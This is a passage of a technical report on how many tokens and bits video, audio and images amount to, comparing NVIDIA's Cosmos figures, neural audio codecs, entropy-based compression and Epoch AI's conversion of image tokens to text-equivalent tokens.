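| Tong and colleagues | 1 | 256 | 1 | 256 | 15,360 |
| Google, Gemini 3 default | 1 | 70 | 1 | 70 | 4,200 |

The highest count is about 1,500 times the lowest. Dropping 29 of every 30 frames accounts for a factor of 30, and the rest comes from using 70 tokens per remaining frame instead of 3,600. Even the lowest count is 22 times the transcript's token count.

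### NVIDIA's 9,000 trillion tokens

The largest published token count for video is NVIDIA's own figure for its first Cosmos models. In the January 2025 announcement, *NVIDIA Makes Cosmos World Foundation Models Openly Available*, Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president of research at NVIDIA, wrote that the company had trained them on 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of data. An NVIDIA page for developers gives 9,000 trillion tokens "including" the 20 million hours, so the total may also cover other data.

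If all the tokens came from the video, the rate is

9 × 10¹⁵ tokens / (20 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds) = 125,000 tokens per second

This is 475 times Google's 263. Neither statement explains how NVIDIA counted, or whether a clip counts again each time the models process it. But the details in NVIDIA's technical paper rule out the most natural reading, that the models processed 9,000 trillion tokens in training.

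NVIDIA pre-trained the models on at most about a twelfth of the 20 million hours of video it collected. Much of the raw video was repetitive or of little use for learning how the physical world behaves, so NVIDIA cut about 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds from it for pre-training. Even if every clip lasted a full minute, they would total only 1.7 million hours.

Repeated passes over those clips could in principle make up the difference, but NVIDIA didn't have enough computing power for that. It trained all the models in the paper on 10,000 H100 chips in three months. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format that NVIDIA used, so the limit for the whole cluster is

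10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds = 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula C = 6ND gives 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹⁵) = 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training even the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, on 9,000 trillion tokens. That is almost three times the limit, and real training runs usually reach less than half of a chip's peak speed. NVIDIA notes that the formula is inaccurate for its video diffusion models, which build a video by gradually removing noise. The formula leaves out the extra computation for long sequences, so the real requirement would be higher.

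The figure can't be the number of tokens processed in training, with or without repeats, even if NVIDIA counted the tokens before merging them in fours. The main model would then have only 2,250 trillion positions to process, but training the smallest of the models that merge tokens, which has 7 billion parameters, would still take 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is more likely to be a single count of the raw collection. Thompson (2025), in *NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset*, reconstructed it by assuming that all 20 million hours were 1920×1080 video at 30 frames per second, and that NVIDIA used its 8×8×8 tokenizer:

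(30 / 8) × (1920 / 8) × (1080 / 8) = 121,500 tokens per second

Over 20 million hours, this makes 8,750 trillion tokens, close to NVIDIA's number without any repeated passes. The match does not prove that Thompson's assumptions are right, because the raw videos ranged from 720p to 4K and other combinations of resolution and tokenizer fit as well or nearly as well. 4K video with the 8×16×16 tokenizer gives the same rate, and 1280×720 video with the 4×8×8 tokenizer gives 108,000 tokens per second. But all of these combinations point to one pass over the raw hours at close to full frame rate.

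The reconstruction also helps explain the gap between NVIDIA's rate and Google's. NVIDIA's count would use 30 frames per second where Google uses one, but temporal compression by a factor of 8 reduces that difference to a factor of 3.75. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from the detail within each frame, for which NVIDIA uses 32,400 tokens and Google uses 258, a factor of 126. NVIDIA's decoder has to rebuild every frame from its tokens, while Google's models have to answer questions about the video.

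NVIDIA's own models received fewer than 125,000 tokens per second of video because NVIDIA shrank the frames and merged the tokens. At 30 frames per second, its diffusion models received about 5,400 in the low-resolution stage of pre-training and 14,000 in the high-resolution stage.

For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA published a different kind of total. It reports that the smaller version, Nano, was pre-trained on 31.05 trillion tokens and the larger one, Super, on 17.86 trillion. Both drew on the same 347.7 million video clips and 767 million images, so these totals must be the number of tokens each model processed, not the size of the dataset. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports a third figure from the company, 20 trillion tokens of multimodal data, which is close to what Super processed in pre-training and the next stage together (17.86 + 1.9 trillion). NVIDIA's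 headline figure fell by a factor of 450 in a year and a half, most likely because the company changed what it counted and not because its training data shrank.

Estimates of how much data the world has depend heavily on the number of tokens assigned to each second of video. At 263 tokens per second, the 20 million hours of video collected for the first Cosmos models come to 19 trillion tokens, less than 4% of the 510 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for text on the indexed web. At 125,000 tokens per second, the same video comes to almost 18 times the estimate for text.

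## Counting tokens in audio

A digital recording stores a sound wave as a list of samples, each a measurement of the air pressure at one instant. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 or 24,000 samples per second. At the higher rate, the soundtrack of the 60-second lecture has 1,440,000 samples, while its transcript has 190 tokens.

A model can treat every audio sample as a token, but it learns little that way. Volhejn (2025), in *Neural audio codecs*, trained a small language model on 1,000 hours of audiobooks, with each sample rounded to one of 256 values. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at once, or 128 milliseconds of sound, which is less than one word. It produced babble with no recognisable words, and ten seconds took half an hour to generate on an H100 chip.

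### From samples to frames

Designers shorten the sequence with a neural codec, a learned compressor that works much like a discrete image tokenizer. Its encoder turns each short stretch of samples, called a frame, into one vector, and a quantizer replaces the vector with one or more codes. With s samples per second and h samples per frame, the frame rate is

f = s / h

*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes EnCodec, a codec from Meta. EnCodec has 320 samples per frame, so at 24,000 samples per second it produces 75 frames per second. Mimi, a newer codec from the French laboratory Kyutai, has 1,920 samples per frame and produces 12.5 frames per second.

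### Residual quantization

One code per frame often isn't enough for good sound. At 6,000 bits per second and 75 frames per second, each frame gets 80 bits, and a single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries, or about 10²⁴. Residual quantization gets the same number of combinations from several small codebooks. The idea dates from the 1980s, and *SoundStream* (2021) applied it to neural codecs. It works as follows:

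1. The quantizer finds the entry in the first codebook that is nearest to the frame's vector.
2. It subtracts that entry from the vector. The difference, or residual, is the error that remains.
3. It finds the entry in the second codebook that is nearest to the residual, and subtracts again.
4. It repeats this with each further codebook. The token for each step is the index number of the chosen entry.
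5. The decoder adds up the chosen entries and turns the sum into sound.

Suppose the vector is the single number 7.3 and there are three codebooks with three entries each. The first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, so the quantizer picks 5, which leaves 2.3. The second contains −2, 0 and 2, so the quantizer picks 2, which leaves 0.3. The third contains −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so the quantizer picks 0.4. The decoder gets 5 + 2 + 0.4 = 7.4, an error of 0.1. The three codebooks store nine entries in total but can express 27 combinations. Eight EnCodec codebooks store 8,192 entries and can express 2⁸⁰ combinations.

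The early codebooks capture most of the signal, so a codec can leave out the later ones and still produce usable sound. The bitrate, in bits per second, depends on how many it keeps:

bitrate = f × Q × log₂ K

Q is the number of codebooks and K is the number of entries in each, so recording one choice of entry takes log₂ K bits. EnCodec's codebooks have 1,024 entries, or 10 bits each. With two codebooks, the bitrate is 75 × 2 × 10 = 1,500 bits per second, rising to 6,000 with eight codebooks and 24,000 with 32. Mimi's codebooks have 2,048 entries, or 11 bits each, so with eight of them the bitrate is 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second. An uncompressed recording with 16 bits per sample needs 384,000 bits per second.

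More codebooks improve the sound, with diminishing returns. In EnCodec's listening tests, people rated clean speech 49 out of 100 at 1,500 bits per second, 83 at 6,000 and 91 at 12,000. They rated the original recordings 95.5.

### One token per frame or one per code

Residual quantization makes the raw token count ambiguous, because each frame has several codes. The simplest approach is to put all the codes in one sequence, which gives f × Q tokens per second, where f is the frame rate and Q is the number of codes per frame. This rate is 600 for EnCodec with eight codebooks and 100 for Mimi.

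Kyutai took a different approach with Moshi, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. The main network adds up the vectors for a frame's codes and processes the frame as one position (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024, *Moshi*). A much smaller network then predicts the individual codes. With the same codec and bitrate, five minutes of speech would take 30,000 positions as a single sequence of codes, but it takes 3,750 in Moshi's main network.

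A codec with a single codebook avoids the ambiguity. *WavTokenizer* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a codec whose single codebook has 4,096 entries. It produces one token per 600 samples, which gives 40 tokens per second, or 480 bits per second at 12 bits per token. A second version produces 75 tokens per second, while DAC, an older codec with nine codebooks, needs 900. Ji and colleagues also tried codebooks of up to 16,384 entries, but the codec made little use of the additional entries when encoding speech.

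According to *Apertus 1.5*, the deciding reason for using WavTokenizer was its single stream of codes, which software built for text could process unchanged. Khandelwal and colleagues used the same rate of 40 tokens per second in their scaling experiments. The Swiss National AI Institute's public summary of Apertus 1.5's training data gives only a range for audio, 10,000 to 1 million hours, which is 1.4 billion to 144 billion tokens at 40 tokens per second.

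### Audio tokens without a codebook

Models that only need to understand sound can use continuous tokens, as many image models do. These often come from the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper works on 30-second segments and turns each into 1,500 vectors, or 50 per second. It pads shorter recordings with silence, so a five-second clip normally produces 1,500 vectors too. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) reports that a system can drop a substantial share of these tokens without retraining.

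*Voxtral* (2025) describes a speech model from Mistral that merges every four encoder vectors into one. This reduces the rate from 50 vectors per second to 12.5, and the length of a 30-minute recording from 90,000 tokens to 22,500. Mistral found that merging by four gave the best balance between sequence length and performance.

Google counts 32 tokens per second of audio for Gemini, or 1,920 per minute. Its guide doesn't explain how the model produces them, so the figure can't be converted to a bitrate.

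### Speech at a few tokens per second

Recent speech tokenizers have much lower frame rates, some close to the token rate of text. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 3.32 text tokens per second in the transcripts of 960 hours of English audiobooks. A tokenizer with 50 frames per second therefore produces about 15 times as many tokens as the text.

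*ZipCodec* (Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2026) reduced the rate to 6.25 frames per second. Each frame has 64 two-bit codes, for a total of 800 bits per second. An earlier codec, FocalCodec-Stream, has the same bitrate but uses 50 frames per second. ZipCodec's reconstructions are clearer. A speech recogniser's transcripts of the original and the reconstruction differed in 2.8% of words for ZipCodec and 3.7% for FocalCodec-Stream. Some of the improvement probably comes from ZipCodec's network, which is more than three times as large.

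The frame rate can also vary with the content. FlexiCodec, the tokenizer used in *FlexiSLM* (2026), merges similar neighbouring frames. Its average rate ranges from 3 to 12.5 frames per second, depending on how similar the frames must be to be merged.

Researchers disagree about how low the frame rate can go. *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (2026) reports stable training down to 6.25 frames per second and severe instability at 3, which it attributes to having too few speech tokens relative to text tokens. In *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026), the word error rate of reconstructed speech was 7% at 12.5 frames per second, 29% at 3.125 and 63% at 1.6. But the two slowest versions both used about 120 bits per frame, so the bitrate fell along with the frame rate, to 375 and then 192 bits per second.

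Ye and colleagues separated the two effects by holding the bitrate at 600 bits per second while reducing the frame rate from 50 to 2.08 frames per second. The word error rate on clean recordings stayed between 2.4% and 3.9%, and their model answered spoken questions best at 4.17 frames per second. Their recognition test was easier in one respect, because the tokens only had to preserve the words, not the voice. Still, the result suggests much of the damage at low frame rates comes from having too few bits.

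Every version of Ye and colleagues' tokenizer produces 50 codes per second, each 12 bits long, so the capacity is always 600 bits per second. The version with 50 frames per second has one code at each position, and the version with 2.08 frames per second has 24. The second version therefore uses 1/24 as many positions for the same audio.

### Tokens for words and tokens for voice

Engineers distinguish semantic tokens, which mainly represent what someone says, from acoustic tokens, which capture the voice and recording quality. Mimi produces both. Its first codebook learns to match the output of WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech, and the other seven learn to reproduce the sound.

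In an early design, Kyutai made the semantic codebook the first step of the residual quantization. The sound got worse, probably because the first code had to serve two purposes and the later codebooks could only encode the error it left. Kyutai then separated the semantic codebook from the other seven and added the two outputs, which gave a better balance between semantic content and sound quality.

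Volhejn tested what the semantic tokens contain by keeping only those tokens from a recording and having a model generate the rest. The new version had the same words in a completely different voice.

The word "semantic" is slightly misleading, though. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) explains that it refers to features that stay stable when the acoustics change, not strictly to the meaning of words. The paper also cites evidence that Mimi's other seven codebooks partly encode pitch, which can distinguish a question from a statement.

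Only one in eight of Mimi's codes is semantic, so most of the tokens in a raw count encode how the speech sounds. To compensate, Kyutai trained Moshi with errors on semantic tokens weighted 100 times as heavily as errors on acoustic ones. Volhejn trained language models on the same 10,000 hours of audiobooks, using Mimi with 32 codebooks and then with eight. The model with eight had a quarter as many tokens to learn from but produced more coherent speech. This is a judgement from a few samples, but it fits his explanation that semantic tokens made up a larger share of what the model had to predict.

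Low frame rates make it harder to preserve both semantic and acoustic information. *Q-SPT* (Yun, Yun and Kim, 2026) compresses the two streams separately, because simply averaging neighbouring frames can discard linguistic information. Language models using its tokens recognised speech more accurately than models using the other tokenizers tested.

### Transcripts as a conversion method

Speech can also be measured by transcribing the recording and counting the text tokens. The lecture averages 187.5 / 60 = 3.1 text tokens per second. Ye and colleagues report a similar average of 3.32, and Défossez and colleagues give 3 to 4 for English in the Moshi paper. An hour of continuous speech is therefore about 11,000 to 14,000 text tokens, compared with 115,200 audio tokens at Google's rate and 144,000 with WavTokenizer.

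The transcript count is a practical conversion factor because it is already in text tokens. It varies little between tokenizers, at least for English, and can be estimated from just the number of hours and the speaking rate. However, it leaves out everything in the recording except the words.

Developers often train on both audio and its transcripts. Adding the transcript tokens to the audio tokens would count the same words twice. For part of its speech data, the Apertus team built two versions of each sequence. Both alternate between sound and text, but clips that are sound in one version are text in the other.

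The bitrates of codecs are also far above the rate at which speech conveys information through words. Coupé, Oh and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019. The languages carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a statement from the French national research centre (CNRS). Speakers of languages with fewer bits per syllable talk faster, so all the languages convey information at similar rates, averaging about 39 bits per second. At that average, a language with 5 bits per syllable would need 7.8 syllables per second, and one with 8 bits would need 4.9.

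At 39 bits per second, the words in the minute of lecture contain 2,340 bits, or less than 300 bytes. WavTokenizer uses 12 times as many bits for the same minute, and Mimi uses 28 times as many. Mimi's semantic codebook alone, at 137.5 bits per second, uses 3.5 times as many bits as the words contain.

The comparison is rough. Some of a codec's codes are predictable, and Défossez and colleagues cut EnCodec's bitrate from 6,000 to 4,100 bits per second by adding a small language model that predicts them. The figure of 39 bits per second is probably also too high for a listener who has followed the lecture and can guess much of the wording. But neither correction comes close to closing the gap, so most of a codec's bits must describe something other than the words.

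### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript drops the speaker's tone, emotion, accent and identity, along with any music or background noise. It also represents interruptions poorly, and Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that people talk over each other for 10 to 20% of spoken time. In the lecture, the transcript would lose the stress on an important word and the laughter after a joke.

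It is unclear how much a model gains from these features. Volhejn reported in October 2025 that voice models trained on audio still couldn't tell whether he was speaking in a high or a low voice. The tokens contained this information, but the models had not learned to use it. He suggests that they had learned from too much synthetic speech, or that tone of voice does little to improve their predictions.

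Music and environmental sound have no transcript, so the transcript method counts a symphony or an hour of birdsong as zero tokens. Lyrics cover only the words of a song, and a written score leaves out the performance. Someone could describe a recording as "rain on a window", but the length of the description would depend on the writer.

Only codec counts remain, and they vary widely. A three-minute piece of music takes 7,200 tokens with WavTokenizer at 40 tokens per second, and 432,000 with EnCodec's stereo version at its highest setting, which uses 16 codebooks at 150 frames per second. The lowest frame rates may not carry over to music, since ZipCodec and many similar tokenizers were trained only on speech. Ji and colleagues warn that adding speech-trained networks to a codec can interfere with how it handles music and other sounds.

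At 3,000 bits per second, listeners rated music compressed with EnCodec at 88 to 90 out of 100 and clean speech at 67, so music isn't necessarily harder to compress than speech.

### The lecture's soundtrack counted both ways

The table shows each method's token count for the 60-second soundtrack. Where a frame has several codes, the table gives two counts, one with one token per frame and the other with one token per code.

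| Method | Frames per second | Codes per frame | Tokens, one per frame | Tokens, one per code | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 32 codebooks | 75 | 32 | 4,500 | 144,000 | 24,000 |
| EnCodec, 2 codebooks | 75 | 2 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Whisper encoder | 50 | none | 3,000 | – | – |
| WavTokenizer | 40 | 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 480 |
| Google | – | – | 1,920 | – | – |
| Mimi, 8 codebooks | 12.5 | 8 | 750 | 6,000 | 1,100 |
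| Voxtral | 12.5 | none | 750 | – | – |
| ZipCodec | 6.25 | 64 | 375 | 24,000 | 800 |
| Ye and colleagues, best rate for spoken questions | 4.17 | 12 | 250 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Transcript | – | – | 190 | 190 | about 39 |

The audio token counts range from 1.3 to about 760 times the transcript's. ZipCodec has one of the lowest counts or one of the highest, depending on whether we count frames or codes as tokens.

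Pauses lower the transcript's token count but don't change any of the audio counts in the table. If the lecturer stopped talking halfway through the recording, the transcript would shrink to about 95 tokens.

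## Measuring media in bits: codecs, codebooks and entropy

ZipCodec encodes the lecture's soundtrack in 48,000 bits, whether they are counted as 375 frames or as 24,000 codes. Regrouping the codes into longer or shorter tokens doesn't change the number of bits, which makes bits an attractive common unit for text, pictures and sound. But one recording can take up very different numbers of bits, depending on the compression method and how much error is acceptable.

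### Entropy and lossless compression

Compression works by using short codes for likely data and long codes for unlikely data. In 1948, Claude Shannon worked out how far this can go. If a source produces symbols x with probabilities p(x), its entropy, in bits per symbol, is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, so a good code can store 1,000 tosses in about 470 bits. Shannon proved that a lossless code, one that lets the receiver recover the data exactly, cannot use fewer bits on average than the entropy.

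A method called arithmetic coding gets very close to this limit if it has good predictions to work with. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with an alphabet of three letters, A, I and X, and the word "AIXI":

1. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The letter A gets the part from 0 to 0.45.
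2. The coder keeps that part and divides it again, using the predictions for the second letter. After A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, so "AI" gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36.
3. After the last letter, the remaining interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341. The coder writes down just enough binary digits to pick out a range inside it. Here they are 0101010, or 7 bits, compared with 32 bits for four letters of plain text.

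The decoder makes the same predictions and repeats the encoder's steps. A likely symbol shrinks the interval only slightly, so it adds few bits. A symbol with probability p adds about −log₂ p bits, which is also its contribution to a language model's cross-entropy loss.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of photographs or sentences, so real compressors rely on a model's estimates, and wrong estimates add bits on average. The average compressed file size is therefore an upper limit on the entropy, and a better model can lower that limit.

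### Why a picture has no single size in bits

Most media files are lossy, which means that the decoder returns something close to the original but not identical. Shannon's theory covers this case too. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits that keeps the average error at or below D. For values that follow a bell curve with variance σ², with squared error as the measure, it is

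R(D) = ½ log₂(σ² / D)

Each additional bit per value cuts the squared error to a quarter. The number of bits per value, R(D), therefore grows without limit as the error D approaches zero. A photograph has a finite lossless size only because the camera rounds each colour value, usually to one of 256 levels. A camera with finer levels would produce a larger lossless file of the same scene.

The number of bits needed also depends on which errors the codec designer cares about, such as wrong pixels, an unnatural look or illegible words on a slide.

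The table below applies typical rates to one frame of the lecture. The lossless rates come from *WaveLLM* (Yu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which compared compressors on a standard set of 24 photographs from Kodak. The JPEG rate uses Epoch AI's figure of 2 MB for a typical high-resolution photograph, which is 1.3 bits per pixel if the photograph has 12 megapixels. The rate for the discrete tokenizers is n × log₂ K bits divided by the number of pixels, where n is the number of tokens and K is the codebook size.

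| Version of the frame | Type | Bits per pixel | Size in kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | lossless | 24 | 2,765 |
| PNG | lossless | 13.1 | 1,503 |
| JPEG XL | lossless | 8.6 | 992 |
| WaveLLM | lossless | 7.5 | 867 |
| JPEG | lossy | 1.3 | 154 |
| SemTok | lossy, learned | 0.125 | 14 |
| Emu3.5 tokenizer | lossy, learned | 0.066 | 7.7 |
| TiTok, 32 tokens | lossy, learned | 0.006 | 0.7 |

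The raw frame is about 4,100 times the size of the smallest version. WaveLLM and PNG are both lossless, meaning they restore every pixel exactly, but WaveLLM's file is 42% smaller. A real lecture frame, with a plain wall and a slide, would probably compress better than Kodak's photographs.

The learned tokenizers reach their low rates by allowing large errors. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) reports a PSNR of 23.05 for SemTok, the tokenizer it introduces, and 15.6 for TiTok. Those scores correspond to typical errors of about 18 and 42 brightness levels out of 255, respectively.

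Video needs far fewer bits per pixel than still pictures, because codecs such as H.264 store mainly the changes between frames. Epoch AI puts an hour of 720p or 1080p video at 1 GB, which is 2.2 million bits per second, a plausible rate for H.264. A second of the lecture video takes 664 million bits uncompressed. At Epoch AI's rate, a second of compressed video takes about a seventh of the space of a 2 MB photograph.

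Newer codecs can use fewer bits. *Understanding is Compression* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a learned codec, DCVC-FM, that used 0.057 bits per pixel, which would be 1.6 million bits per second for the lecture. The paper's own method, which uses an image generator to restore some of the lost detail, used less than half as many bits at a slightly higher PSNR. The comparison with H.264 is rough because the paper's clips were only 256×256 pixels and Epoch AI gives no measure of quality with its figure.

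### Language models as compressors

An arithmetic coder needs a probability for each possible next symbol, and a language model produces these probabilities. Any language model can therefore serve as a lossless compressor, and the lower its loss on a text, the smaller the compressed file.

Delétang and colleagues tested whether this also works for images and sound. They ran Chinchilla and Llama 2, which were trained mainly on text, on three 1 GB datasets: Wikipedia articles, greyscale patches of photographs, and audiobook speech reduced to 8 bits per sample. They converted the pixels and sound samples into text characters and gave the models 2,048 bytes at a time. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

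| Compressor | Wikipedia | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech without training on either medium. The paper's abstract lists Chinchilla's figures as 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Both are exactly 4.6 points below those in the table, so the abstract probably wasn't updated when the accounting was corrected.

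Chinchilla compresses text to 0.66 bits per byte, greyscale images to 3.8 bits per pixel and speech to about 27,000 bits per second. The speech figure is almost 700 times the 39 bits per second that speakers convey in words.

Later work makes the success on images and sound look less general. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) repeated the test on recordings with the usual 16 or 24 bits per sample. Llama 2 compressed the audio less than FLAC did on every dataset except one of 8-bit speech. On 16-bit audiobooks, FLAC shrank the files by a factor of 1.74, Llama 2 by 1.64, and a much smaller model trained on audio by 2.11.

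At 24 bits, even the audio-trained model compressed recordings less than FLAC did (1.48 versus 1.63). Long and colleagues suggest that the lowest bits of such recordings are largely inaudible noise, which FLAC may already store about as compactly as possible. If so, a lossless file of a high-quality recording contains some bits that no model could learn to predict.

PNG was a weak baseline for images. On Kodak's colour photographs, the method of Delétang and colleagues needs 11.9 bits per pixel, fewer than PNG's 13.1 but many more than JPEG XL's 8.6. Much of the gap to JPEG XL comes from how the pixels are fed to the model. In *LUMI*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026) left a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unchanged and trained only small modules that pass pixel values in and probabilities out. On half of the Kodak set, this cut the rate by almost a third, from 12.6 to 8.6 bits per pixel.

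*WaveLLM* separates each picture into coarse shapes and layers of finer detail, then uses a fine-tuned Llama model to predict the values. The version with 1 billion parameters needs 8.6 bits per pixel, and the one with 3 billion needs 7.5. Even larger models may well need fewer bits for the same photographs.

*Understanding is Compression* (Li and colleagues) reports that a model trained on images achieved a lossless compression ratio of 6.3 on a set of professional photographs, far above the other results. Two years later, WaveLLM achieved only 3.6 on a similar set. The abstract of Li's paper also claims twice the lossless compression of H.264 for video, but the results section gives gains of just over 20% for static scenes and at least 50% for dynamic ones. It is safer to rely on the later, lower figures.

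None of these rates includes the size of the compressor. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 GB, so counting them would make each compressed dataset 140 times the size of the original. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss et al., 2025) confirms that large models compress worse than standard compressors when their size is counted, and looks for smaller models that can compete. Leaving the model out is reasonable when estimating the world's data, because trillions of files could share one model.

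### The codebook adjustment

Epoch AI used bits to convert image tokens into text tokens for its forecast of AI training up to 2030. A token from a codebook of K entries can carry at most log₂ K bits. A text vocabulary of 65,536 entries is 2¹⁶, so a text token can carry at most 16 bits. The conversion is

text-equivalent tokens = n × log₂(K) / 16

For MAGVIT-v2, 256 tokens and K = 2¹⁸ give 256 × 18 / 16 = 288, which Epoch AI rounds to 290. For TiTok, Epoch AI used 32 tokens and K = 2¹¹, which gives 32 × 11 / 16 = 22.

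The codebook size given for TiTok is wrong. Yu and colleagues used 1,024 (2¹⁰) codes in their preliminary experiments and 4,096 (2¹²) in the final models, so the 32-token version should come to 32 × 12 / 16 = 24. The error is only 8%, and the choice of text vocabulary matters about as much. With a vocabulary of 262,144 entries, like the largest in current use, the divisor would be 18 and the two results would be 256 and 21.

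The adjustment corrects a distortion in raw token counts. Chameleon and the Emu3.5 tokenizer both turn a 512×512 image into 1,024 tokens, but Emu3.5's codebook is 16 times as large. After the adjustment, Chameleon's image counts as 832 text-equivalent tokens and Emu3.5's as 1,088.

### How many bits a text token really holds

The main flaw is the divisor of 16 bits per text token. A token would carry that much only if all 65,536 vocabulary entries were equally likely at every position. Real text is much more predictable. After "the United States of", for example, a good model can encode "America" in a small fraction of a bit.

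The actual number of bits per token follows from a model's loss. Some papers, such as *Byte Language Models* (2026), convert losses from nats, which use the natural logarithm, to bits by dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69). English text has about 4.3 bytes per token, so Chinchilla's 0.66 bits per byte comes to 2.9 bits per token. That is probably too low for new text, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and the model may have memorized some of the articles. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes a test that reduces this problem by measuring how well 80 models compress texts collected in July 2026.

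*Parameter Golf* (2026), which analyses a challenge to improve a compact language model, gives a higher figure. The model entrants started from needs 1.22 bits per byte. Its tokens are short, at about 2.4 bytes, so each holds 2.9 bits. A token of the usual 4.3 bytes would hold 5.3 bits. The best current models are vastly larger and should predict better, so 2.9 to 5.3 bits per token is a reasonable range for ordinary English.

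TiTok's 384 bits come to 72 text tokens at 5.3 bits per token, or 132 at 2.9. The codebook adjustment gives 24, which by this measure is too low by a factor of 3 to 5.5. MAGVIT-v2's 4,608 bits come to between 870 and 1,590 text tokens, while the codebook adjustment gives 288.

This correction goes too far if it treats only the text as predictable. The 384 bits are a capacity as well, and a model that has learned how image tokens follow one another could store them in fewer. A consistent formula uses measured bits on both sides:

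text-equivalent tokens = n × bits per image token / bits per text token

A small language model reduced the bitrate of EnCodec's audio codes by about a third. The same reduction would bring TiTok's image down to 262 bits, or 50 to 90 text tokens. The true reduction may be smaller. Yu and colleagues infer from how their image generator trained that TiTok's tokens are less redundant than ordinary grid tokens, though this evidence is indirect.

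Dividing by 16 would be correct if image tokens, like text tokens, used 18 to 33% of their capacity. Each of TiTok's 12-bit tokens would then hold only 2.2 to 4 bits of information, which seems unlikely for a code designed to compress a whole picture into 48 bytes.

Even with a better divisor, the token count depends far more on how much distortion is allowed. At WaveLLM's lossless rate, the same 256×256 picture takes about 493,000 bits, or 93,000 to 170,000 text tokens. That is almost 1,300 times as many bits as TiTok uses. Information theory doesn't determine which of the two a forecaster should use, since that depends on which details help a model learn.

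### The lecture in bits

The table gives the size of the 60-second lecture in bits and converts it to text-equivalent tokens in two ways. The lossless figure for sound uses the compression ratio of 2.08 that Long and colleagues' audio-trained model reached on a similar speech recording. The transcript's size is its 187.5 tokens multiplied by 2.9 to 5.3 bits per token.

| Version of the lecture | Bits | Tokens at 16 bits each | Tokens at 2.9 to 5.3 bits each |
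|---|---|---|---|
| Video, uncompressed | 39.8 billion | 2.5 billion | 7.5 to 13.7 billion |
| Video, H.264 at 1 GB per hour | 133 million | 8.3 million | 25 to 46 million |
| Video, Emu3.5 tokenizer, 1 frame per second | 3.7 million | 230,000 | 690,000 to 1.3 million |
| Video, TiTok, 1 frame per second at 256×256 pixels | 23,040 | 1,440 | 4,300 to 7,900 |
| Sound, uncompressed | 23 million | 1.4 million | 4.3 to 7.9 million |
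| Sound, lossless | 11 million | 690,000 | 2.1 to 3.8 million |
| Sound, Mimi | 66,000 | 4,100 | 12,500 to 22,800 |
| Sound, WavTokenizer | 28,800 | 1,800 | 5,400 to 9,900 |
| Transcript | 540 to 990 | 34 to 62 | 190 |

The versions of the video differ by a factor of 1.7 million, those of the sound by a factor of 800, and those of the transcript by at most a factor of two.

The transcript's rate of 9 to 17 bits per second is also well below the estimate of 39 for speech, probably because a language model uses more of the preceding text to predict each word.

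The transcript is a useful check on the divisor, because a text should convert to its own token count. Dividing the transcript's bits by 16 gives 34 to 62 tokens, but it actually has 190.

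## Why raw token counts overstate useful information

The Emu3.5 tokenizer needs 3.7 million bits for the lecture video even at one frame per second, while the transcript holds fewer than 1,000. The images add useful information, but hardly 3,700 times as much as the words. Raw token counts for media overstate useful information for four reasons: neighbouring patches and frames are largely predictable from each other, much of the detail in a picture is irrelevant to any task, many images and clips are near-copies of others, and text already describes much of what pictures show.

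### Neighbouring patches and frames predict each other

An OpenAI team measured how predictable images are. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models of many sizes to predict photographs one colour value at a time, and fitted a curve to the losses:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the size of the model or the computation used to train it, and x₀ and α are constants that depend on the kind of data. The second term shrinks as x grows. L∞ is the loss that an unlimited model would still have, so it estimates the entropy of the data.

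The table gives the team's estimates, converted from nats to bits, for the same collection of photographs at three sizes. Each of a pixel's three colour values counts as one token.

| Image size | Tokens | Estimated bits per image | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 192 | 870 | 4.5 |
| 16×16 | 768 | 2,900 | 3.8 |
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 9,800 | 3.2 |

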